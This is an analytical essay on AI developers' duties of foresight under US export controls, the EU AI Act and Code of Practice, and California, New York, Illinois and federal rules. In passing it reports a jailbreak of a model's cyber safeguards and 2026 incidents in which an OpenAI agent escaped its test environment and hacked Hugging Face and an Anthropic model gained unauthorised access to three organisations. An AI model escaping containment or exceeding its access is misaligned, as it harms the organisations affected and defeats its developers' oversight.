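In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that treated some AI model weights as controlled technology. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) describes a worldwide licence requirement for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Like the compute threshold in EU law, this one could apply before anyone had tested the model. The Bureau of Industry and Security made exceptions to the new controls for destinations that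 raised no security concerns.

Companies that rented out computers also had to consider where a customer might send a model before it had been trained. An American cloud provider might train a model for the American subsidiary of a foreign company, which could then send the weights to its parent. Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* notes that the bureau made this situation a new red flag. According to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025), a provider could be aiding a violation if its customer exported the model unlawfully, so it should ask about the customer's plans and apply for a licence if required.

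The rule never took practical effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the bureau began to rescind it and told its staff not to enforce it, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) records. American companies and allied governments had protested against it. The entry for model weights stayed in the regulations until the bureau removed it on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

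### The letter to Anthropic

On 12 June 2026, while that entry was dormant, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the AI developer Anthropic an "is informed" letter. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring its Mythos and Fable models to any destination, or to any foreign person anywhere. Bloomberg saw a copy, and its report in The Straits Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, says the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) confirms that it received the order and that the order covered its own foreign employees. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

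Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable has safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks. The letter did not explain the government's concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around those safeguards. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) traces the information to a researcher at Amazon. Anthropic replied that the demonstration it had reviewed found only minor software flaws that were already known and that other public models could also find. It also said that thousands of hours of testing, partly with the US government, had revealed no method that broadly defeated the safeguards. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this account, but the government had published no evidence to check it against.

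Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone that evening. A second letter, on 26 June, let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5. The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* (Republic World).

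Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two legal grounds in the first letter. One was the department's power under the 2018 Act to set interim controls on emerging technologies. Congress had wanted officials to identify such technologies early and in public, but the department used the Act to issue a private order about a product already on sale. The other ground was the risk of diversion to military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. That risk is relevant to a model that can find unknown software flaws, but it does not obviously justify requiring a licence for every Canadian.

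It is also unclear whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. The weights stay on the developer's servers, and in three advisory opinions since 2009 the bureau had treated remote use of cloud software as outside its control. A bill to give the bureau power over remote access was still before Congress. One Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the order exceeded the government's authority. Mondaq suggests that the bureau could instead publish technical criteria in 0Y521, a holding category for items not yet on the main list. Developers would then know beforehand what worries the government.

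The ordinary knowledge standard would not work well for a mass service. Suppose a model has 100 million users and one in a million intends serious harm. The developer can be almost certain that about a hundred users are dangerous, but any particular user is very unlikely to be one of them. The developer therefore has no knowledge of misuse if the test applies to each customer, but has had it since the first day if the test applies to the whole service. Export law developed around separate sales to identifiable buyers and doesn't settle which reading is right for a mass service.

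### After the first sale

American export controls cover re-exports and many transfers within a foreign country, so the common criticism that export controls bind only the first seller is too simple in law. In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security extended the principle with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule on advanced AI chips in foreign data centres. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will supply a significant amount of computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. The threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a 2022 model.

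If a Norwegian data centre buys chips to serve local banks and two years later rents that much capacity to a Chinese company, it needs its own licence. This applies even if it bought the chips second-hand and never dealt with the American exporter. Because the duty applies to whoever holds the chips, the first seller does not have to predict every later use.

The first seller must now ask more questions. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that exporters should keep records of how a data centre checks its customers, and must treat missing answers as a red flag. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reads the rule more strictly, saying that an exporter presumptively knows of a violation if the data centre can't or won't provide enough information. WilmerHale also doubts whether Congress has given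 the bureau power to regulate all of this. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) objects that the bureau now says its 2023 rules already prohibited renting advanced computing power to Chinese companies, which many in the industry had believed was lawful. Companies that rented it out would have had to foresee the regulator's interpretation as well as their customers' behaviour.

The critics have a stronger argument about published weights. Once thousands of people have copied a file, a licence requirement can no longer usefully restrain any of them. The January 2025 rule therefore exempted open-weight models, along with closed models less powerful than the best open one. But this meant that a developer who needed a licence to send weights to one foreign company could publish them to the whole world without one. A control designed to limit misuse would have to apply before publication.

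A closed model on the developer's own servers is easier to control than most exports. The Ohio company can't switch off a fermenter that has reached a weapons laboratory, but Anthropic withdrew two models within hours. A developer can also watch for suspicious use and block individual accounts. Reddie warns that this lets private companies decide who can use important technology, although their commercial interests may conflict with public ones. Export control doesn't cover an American who misuses a model at home, which is a matter for domestic safety laws.

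## What must AI developers foresee under European Union law?

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places duties of foresight on AI developers, regardless of who their customers are. It calls these developers providers, a term that broadly covers anyone who develops an AI system or model and puts it on the EU market, wherever they are based. The Act sets one test of foresight for AI systems with a particular purpose and another for the general-purpose models that many of those systems run on.

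### Misuse and systemic risk

The test for AI systems is "reasonably foreseeable misuse". Article 3 of the AI Act defines this as use that departs from a system's intended purpose but "may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems". The provider sets the intended purpose in its instructions, advertising and technical documents.

This test matters mainly for high-risk systems, such as software for hiring or deciding who gets credit. Under Article 9 of the Act, the provider must evaluate the risks of foreseeable misuse as well as those of normal use. The provider's instructions must describe these risks, and human supervision must aim to limit them. A 2026 amendment postponed these duties until December 2027 at the earliest.

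"Misuse" in the AI Act covers carelessness and convenience as well as deliberate harm. Suppose a company sells software that ranks applicants for warehouse jobs. A manager who has to cut staff runs current employees' files through it and dismisses those with the lowest scores. He means no harm, but he is misusing the software, and the company should probably have foreseen this. An applicant who hides instructions to the software in her CV is also misusing it.

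A general-purpose model has no single purpose to depart from, so the Act uses the concept of "systemic risk" instead. This is a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of such models. It must be able to spread at scale and have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. *Recital 110*, one of the Act's explanatory notes, lists misuse among the conditions that influence systemic risk (the copy cited here is hosted by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk).

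High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the threshold rises as those models improve. If every leading model of 2026 can help a novice with a dangerous chemical, a small company's model that gives the same help in 2028 may no longer be among the most advanced. Its help might then not count as a systemic risk, even though it would be just as useful to a poisoner.

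Neither definition states how likely an effect must be before a provider should foresee it. American guidance on biological research does exclude results that are "technically possible, but highly unlikely". The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of harm, which gives a provider a reason to take an unlikely catastrophe seriously. But it leaves the provider to decide how to weigh the two.

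### Giving notice before the model exists

*Article 51*, on the same Commission site, presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. *Article 52* requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition or of when "it becomes known that it will be met", so the duty can begin before there is a model to test.

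Engineers usually estimate training compute by multiplying 6 by the number of parameters (the model's weights) and by the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training data. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token, about two to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct it. Suppose a company in Lyon plans a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens:

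6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

The planned training compute is 3.6 times the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. If the company settles the plan on 1 March, the notice is due by 15 March. If training then starts on 1 April and runs at a steady pace for 90 days, the model will not pass the threshold until about 26 April, six weeks after the notice was due.

If trained on four trillion tokens, the same model would need 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP, and the presumption would not apply. Further training could still take it over the threshold, because the compute used is added to the earlier total. According to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm's summary of the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, anything the original developer later does to the model is part of the same model's lifecycle.

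*EU AI Act unpacked 27*, a note from the law firm Freshfields, explains that under those guidelines a model's lifecycle starts with its first large pre-training run, the long stage in which it learns from bulk data. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* adds that the obligations apply from the start of that run. A developer therefore needs its compute estimate before the run begins to know which duties it owes from the first day. It can hardly plead ignorance, since recital 112 of the Act notes that developers allocate computing power well in advance. The developer can make the estimate by multiplying numbers from its own plan, which is easier than judging a stranger's intentions, as an exporter must.

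A provider can contest the presumption. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) says the provider must show, from the model's capabilities, that the model poses no systemic risk. Article 52 lets the provider include this argument in its notification. The Lyon company would have to argue this about an untrained model, so it could only forecast the model's capabilities.

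The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold. Its criteria include test results, the model's autonomy and tools, and whether at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Most of these facts are available only later. *Recital 111*, another explanatory note, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, acknowledges that people may understand a model's full range of capabilities better after it reaches the market.

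### From the Act to the Code of Practice

According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, Article 55 of the Act requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the model secure. Article 55 does not explain how to foresee a risk.

The details are in a voluntary Code of Practice that independent experts drafted for the Commission and published in July 2025. CSET expects companies that sign the Code to have less paperwork and more legal certainty than those that prove compliance another way. But following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act, according to the Code's objectives (reproduced in Zacherl 2025, *Code of Practice*).

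Its chapter on safety and security, available in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, begins the assessment with identifying risks. Every signatory must consider four:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents
- humans losing control of a model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers.

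Apart from loss of control, these risks mainly concern misuse. A signatory must also look for other systemic risks, using what it knows about its own and similar models. The chapter invokes the precautionary principle here, so companies should extrapolate from current trends in research and adoption when scientific data are too poor for a complete assessment.

Next, the signatory writes scenarios for each risk, describing how the harm might come about. The measure on scenarios is one sentence long and requires their number and level of detail to be "appropriate". For attacks on computer networks, the Lyon company might describe a criminal gang that uses the model to find a flaw in hospital software, writes a program to exploit it and locks the patient records of forty hospitals. The company would then estimate how probable and severe the harm is. The estimate may be a number or a word such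 as "moderate".

The company must also define risk tiers, levels of danger that it can measure in terms of what a model is able to do. The Code requires at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. For cyberattacks, the Lyon company could choose these:

| Tier | What the model can do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Find known types of flaw in small programs |
| 2 | Find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used software, with an expert's help |
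| 3 | Break into a well-defended network without help |

For each tier, the company describes the safeguards it would need. It then decides whether the risk is acceptable, leaving a safety margin for mistakes. The margin must account for the "historical accuracy of similar assessments", so a company whose earlier assessments were too optimistic should leave a wider one.

### Forecasting the next tier

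Measure 1.1 contains the Code's most explicit duty of foresight. For each risk with tiers, the company must estimate when it "reasonably foresee[s]" that it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its existing models has reached. The estimates may be ranges of dates or probabilities, and may draw on surveys and forecasts made jointly with other companies. The company must justify its estimates and state its assumptions and uncertainties.

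These estimates go into the company's safety framework, which must be ready within four weeks of the notice to the Commission and at least two weeks before release. If the Lyon company gives notice on 15 March and has no framework yet, its forecast is due by 12 April, two weeks before the training run passes the threshold.

A company whose earlier models have reached only tier 1 might estimate a 20 per cent chance of having a tier 2 model within six months and a 60 per cent chance within a year. It could base this on how quickly its last three models improved on the same tests and how much more computing power it has bought. If its new model reaches tier 2 after four months, the company has not broken the Code, because its estimate allowed for that. A rival that wrote "not before 2029" and gave no reasons would be in breach even if it turned out to be right.

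Measure 1.1 thus requires a reasoned forecast rather than a correct one, which seems fair given the uncertainty. This is also consistent with Article 101 of the Act, which allows the Commission to fine providers for intentional or negligent infringements. An honest and careful mistake should therefore not lead to a fine.

The company draws the tiers, makes the forecast and judges the result. This is a weakness because it could set tier 2 so high that no model will reach it for years. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, receives the full framework and can challenge it. The company has to publish only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or limit the risks. Outsiders may therefore never be able to compare a company's forecasts with what happened. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has published a sample framework based largely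 on the Code, with a section headed "Estimated timelines to higher tiers". If companies published that section with dates, researchers could at least check how accurate the forecasts were.

The Code gives much less attention to foreseeing benefits. It encourages safeguards that reduce biological risks without needlessly weakening a model's usefulness in medicine. But none of its measures requires a company to estimate how much good a model might do, or to count that good when deciding whether a risk is acceptable. A company may therefore overlook benefits that nobody will pay for.

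### Before and after release

During development, a signatory runs quick tests at points it has chosen in advance, such as after a certain amount of training. Before release, it must complete a full assessment, normally with independent evaluators. It may go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable. It must also act if it can reasonably foresee that they will soon become unacceptable.

The company explains its decision in a report, which the AI Office should receive by the time of release, or up to 15 business days later if the Office has an interim version and thinks the company is acting in good faith. The report must set out the foreseeable conditions under which the company's reasoning would no longer hold. For the Lyon company, one condition might be that someone publishes a free tool that lets its model test attacks automatically. If such a tool comes out in October, the company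 has to reopen its assessment. The company therefore doesn't have to predict exactly when the tool will appear, which is close to Collingridge's advice to prefer decisions that people can correct.

After release, the company watches how people use the model, for example through user reports and public forums. For its most capable models, it generally updates the report every six months and describes how it intends to develop them over the next six. Once it learns that its model was involved in a serious incident, it must report the incident within two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death, and fifteen days for other serious harm.

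### Who signed and who refused

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French company Mistral are among the Code's signatories, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), a news report on the Act's enforcement. Google signed but warned that the Act and the Code could slow AI development in Europe.

PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that Meta refused to sign the Code of Practice. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. He is partly right, since the Code includes tiers and timelines that Article 55 does not mention. But developers would find it hard to carry out a general duty to assess risks without something similar, and Meta must still comply with Article 55 by its own methods.

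Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter of the Code. It supported work on AI safety but called other parts of the Code harmful to innovation, and objected in particular to the copyright rules. This suggests that xAI found the foresight duties less objectionable than other parts of the Code.

### Is compute a good trigger?

A compute threshold can be used before training, and it is also a rough guide to capability, because models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable. *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (AI Frontiers, July 2025) found that 10^25 FLOP covered every frontier model of the time.

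The threshold of 10^25 FLOP does not rise automatically as frontier models use more compute. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would owe these duties. In a statement published with the chapter, they cited estimates that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years, many of them far from the frontier. They wanted the Commission to raise the threshold, make the presumption easier to contest, or explore thresholds based on capabilities. Some American laws set a threshold ten times higher. The Act requires the Commission to adjust the number when technical progress makes this necessary, but the official text of 27 July 2026 still has 10^25.

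Efficiency gains cause the opposite error. Suppose engineers cut the compute needed for the same performance by two-thirds each year. A model as capable as the Lyon company's would need 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP after one year and 4 × 10^24 after two, which is well under the threshold. By then it might not be a frontier model, in which case the threshold would be right to exclude it under the Act's relative definition. But a model that can help someone attack a hospital remains dangerous when better models appear. A specialised model trained only on genetic sequences might also be dangerous with far less compute, and may not count as general-purpose.

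A model can also become more capable without further training. If its developer runs it on a problem for an hour instead of a minute, or connects it to a web browser and a programming tool, it may succeed at tasks it used to fail. None of this extra computing counts as training. The Code addresses this later, by treating new tools and longer computation as reasons to update the risk assessment, but this doesn't help with models below the threshold, which the rules don't cover.

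Orrick reports that under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For the Lyon model, that threshold would be 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Removing a model's safeguards can take a tiny fraction of that, so someone could do it without becoming a provider under this rule. The original developer still has to consider how easily others could remove the safeguards.

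Despite these faults, the compute threshold may be good enough for deciding which developers must examine their models, though the faults would be serious if it were used to decide which models are dangerous. A dangerous model below the threshold may go unexamined, which is a worse error for misuse than making the developer of a harmless model above it give notice and do some testing. Raising the threshold, as the drafters suggested, would catch fewer harmless models but miss more dangerous ones. Capability tests could correct both errors, but only once there is a model to test. It is probably sensible to keep using compute for early notice and to use tests to decide which duties continue, and the Act already allows much of this.

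### Enforcement since August 2026

These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Models already on the market by that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to demand information, test models, order safeguards, have a model withdrawn, and fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes informal technical talks as the "first tool of choice", with these powers reserved for cases where talks are not enough.

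The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information that same month. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer, dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Mondaq describes two sets. One asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data, and concerned copyright and transparency. A request does not mean that the Commission has found a breach, and no fine is publicly known.

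In October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests. The requests followed incidents in the summer in which an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, says the companies had volunteered documents but the AI Office found them insufficient. Judging by the public accounts, the incidents were failures of control during testing rather than misuse.

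Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers such incidents at all. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* accepted that the rules do not apply during testing. But the official said the Act would apply if a model got out of the test environment and affected the EU market, which they said had happened with Hugging Face.

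Under that reading, a developer would have no duties under the Act while it could still prevent the escape, and would acquire them only once the harm had begun, which fits poorly with a duty of foresight. The reading is also hard to reconcile with the guidelines, which start the obligations at the first large training run. The two could be reconciled if the early duties bound only developers that intend to market the model, but a company that means to keep its model in-house would then avoid them, much as it could under the Council of Europe's convention. OpenAI and Anthropic would find it harder to argue that they have no early duties, since they signed a Code that covers development before release, but the Code is voluntary and a court might not treat it as extending the law.

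The AI Office's own capacity for foresight is another concern. In their 2025 statement, the drafters of the safety chapter complained that it was "nobody's job" there to scan the frontier of AI development and consider what it meant for the Office's work. They wanted a technical foresight unit and 100 staff for AI safety. The Commission has since said that it has built the structures it needs for enforcement, and Arab48 reports that a panel of 60 scientific experts advises it. In 2024, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues surveyed 29 European specialists, few of them from industry, for *Governing rapid technological change* (2025). The specialists broadly agreed that whether AI rules last will depend more on enforcement than on their scope or technical details. If so, much depends on the AI Office's ability to judge whether developers' forecasts are careful or merely convenient.

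## What must AI developers foresee under American law?

Congress has not passed an equivalent of the EU's AI Act. State laws impose the main duties of foresight on developers of frontier models in the United States, while the federal government relies on voluntary agreements. Since 2023, American politicians have mostly moved away from imposing duties that begin before training and towards requiring developers to publish information before release.

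### The 2023 order on dual-use models

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters that did well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. It also covered models that "could be easily modified" to do well at those tasks. The examples included helping non-experts make biological weapons, automating cyberattacks and evading human control.

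The words about modification accounted for how quickly a model can change. A newly finished model may fail at a dangerous task, then succeed after a week of cheap extra training. A developer also could not escape the definition by adding safeguards, which someone else might remove.

Biden's 2023 executive order on AI relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry. Companies had to report any current or planned training of dual-use foundation models, how they protected the model weights, and what their safety tests found. Until the Commerce Department set its own technical threshold, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. A company planning a run of 2 × 10^26 operations had to tell the government, but it did not have to predict what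 the model would be able to do or wait for permission, so officials had to work out the dangers themselves.

In September 2024 the department proposed requiring quarterly reports on any training planned for the next six months. It had not finalised the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that he did so through a general order on "harmful" executive actions. He objected that such rules held back American companies. In his own AI order of June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Trump credits his administration with "slashing the bureaucratic constraints" on developers.

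### California's vetoed bill

California's legislature went much further in August 2024, when it passed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. The bill required developers, before training began, to secure the model against theft, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol stating how they would test the model and when they would shut it down.

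Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It would have had to take reasonable care to prevent such harm, and could not have released the model if an unreasonable risk remained. Outside auditors would have checked the developer's compliance every year.

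SB 1047 would have required a developer to decide, before training a model, how it would find out whether the model was dangerous and what result would make it stop. The developer would not have had to know the answer in advance, and would still have had little money at stake in it. This requirement seems reasonable. It would have been harder to judge what counted as an unreasonable risk, because a court would probably have decided that only after something had gone wrong.

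Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He argued that a law aimed at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. This is a fair criticism of the trigger, but it could equally support a broader law. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) attributes the veto to the technology industry's objections. Newsom wanted rules "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities" (quoted in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*), and a group of experts began work on them. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), recommended an approach it called "trust but verify".

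### What SB 53 requires

Wiener's second bill, SB 53, became law exactly a year after the veto and took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers catastrophic risk, which it defines as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The definition applies only if the model also gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

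The Act does not define "foreseeable" or "material". Unlike the guidance for American biologists, it also does not specify whose expectations count. A developer in California that sees a 1 per cent chance of its model helping someone kill a thousand people could probably argue either way on whether that risk is material.

The definition also leaves out much misuse. If a model helped twenty poisoners kill ten people each, 200 people would die, but no single incident would pass the threshold of 50 deaths. If a gang used a model to attack a hospital network and directed every step, the attack would not fit the part of the definition on cyberattacks, because humans would be overseeing the model. The definition also excludes help that amounts to information already publicly available in much the same form.

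A developer comes under SB 53 once it starts training a model for which it has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Heavier duties apply to "large" frontier developers, whose annual revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) sets out the main heavier duties.

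A large developer must publish, and review every year, a safety framework that explains how it assesses thresholds of dangerous capability and applies safeguards. Before releasing a new or substantially modified model, it must publish a report summarising its risk assessments. It must also send the California Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from its internal use of its models, normally every three months. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

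Suppose a California company finishes a model in March, lets its engineers use it, and releases it in September. The public may learn nothing about the model's risks until September, but the state should have a summary of them by about June, which it must keep confidential. SB 53 therefore applies to some extent before release, which the Council of Europe's convention largely does not. But SB 53 does not require a protocol before training, as SB 1047 would have.

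The penalty is at most $1 million per violation. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, that is 0.2 per cent of revenue, whereas the EU could fine the same company $15 million. The Act also prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer whose careful forecast turns out to be wrong should therefore not be liable for it.

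### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version would have forbidden a large developer to release a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December after legislators agreed to amend it. The amendments removed this prohibition and brought the rest of the Act close to SB 53. Legislatures in two states had now passed a rule that could keep a dangerous model off the market, but neither rule became law.

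Illinois followed with its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, signed on 6 July 2026 and summarised by National Law Review (2026).

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, as amended) | Illinois (2026 Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bearer | Frontier developers, mainly those with revenue above $500 million | Much the same | Much the same |
| Trigger | Training with more than 10^26 operations | The same | Training above a computing threshold |
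| Foresight standard | "Foreseeable and material" risk of catastrophe | Close to California's | The developer's own process for assessing catastrophic risk |
| Required acts | Framework, report before release, summaries of internal risk, incident reports within 15 days | Framework, disclosures, incident reports within 72 hours | Framework, report by release, annual outside audit, incident reports within 72 hours |
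| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with the framework and audits from 2028 |

New York also creates an oversight office within its Department of Financial Services, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). In Illinois, a large developer will have to keep a disclosure statement on file with the state's emergency agency to develop or operate a frontier model there. The statement covers matters such as ownership and contacts, so filing it is a form of registration and does not mean the state has approved the model.

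The annual audit is Illinois's main addition. The auditor must be independent, know frontier-model safety, and report on whether the company substantially complies with the Act and has adequate internal controls. A company could pass the audit by faithfully following a weak framework, but the audit would expose a company that publishes an impressive framework and ignores it, which outsiders would struggle to detect. California has since moved in the same direction. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* describes two laws, signed in September 2026, that set standards for AI auditors and create a public register of them.

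None of the three states requires developers to estimate the possible benefits of their models. This omission matters less than it would in an approval system, because the laws don't require anyone to weigh the risk against anything.

### Federal policy by agreement

Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 restored some early federal scrutiny, but on a voluntary basis. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are "covered frontier models", using classified tests of how well they can carry out cyber operations. A developer may ask whether a model it is still working on qualifies. If the model does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. Under section 3(c), nothing in this part of the order authorises a mandatory licence or clearance for new models.

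A developer can't tell before training whether its model will be covered, and it may not be able to tell afterwards either, because the tests are classified. Officials finished the voluntary framework in early August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. It was still secret a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

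De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that reviewing powerful models before release is reasonable but objects to the secrecy. She suggests that the government follow the practice of export control lists by publishing the criteria for which models it will test, based on computing power or capability, and keeping the tests themselves secret. Developers could then plan ahead without the government revealing the tests to attackers.

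Under the order, officials and developers are to choose trusted partners who get early access to a covered model, so that these partners can strengthen their defences before others can use the model to attack. Agencies should also help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get such tools. Few other rules on frontier AI include a plan for putting a dangerous capability to good use first.

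The Congressional Research Service notes that major developers might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or 30 days might be too short to find the risks. The tests also cover only cyber capabilities, so a model that could greatly help someone poison people would not qualify if it were useless for hacking.

After the summer's incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed a broader accord on 29 September 2026. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four parts. Each company promises to monitor its models' capabilities, including in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, both during training and after release. An internal team will check that the controls work, an outside auditor will assess them, and a board committee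 will oversee all of this.

Monitoring during training starts earlier than most of the duties in SB 53. But the accord names no level of danger at which a company must stop, and it isn't legally enforceable. The signatories suggested that it might make sense to turn these steps into law as the technology evolves. Trump has also set up a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. According to *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Clayton promised an assessment of AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, which means by around the start of February 2027.

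### Proposals to require testing

The American AI Security Act, introduced in the House on 10 November 2026 by Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, would require developers to submit covered AI models for review before release. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would give the NSA access to the model and information about its training, safety tests and release plans. The agency would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days, which could be extended by another 30, and the developer would generally have to follow its recommendations before release.

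If the government failed to finish its review in time, the developer could release the model anyway. This protects companies and their customers from a slow agency, but the safeguard fails when officials are busiest. Substantial modifications would need a review too. A company that made one every six weeks could have a model under review most of the time, and an understaffed agency might miss many of its deadlines.

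The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is closer to the state laws. Under the bill, developers would publish information about their models, write plans for severe risks, report incidents and submit to independent verification (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk" (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026).

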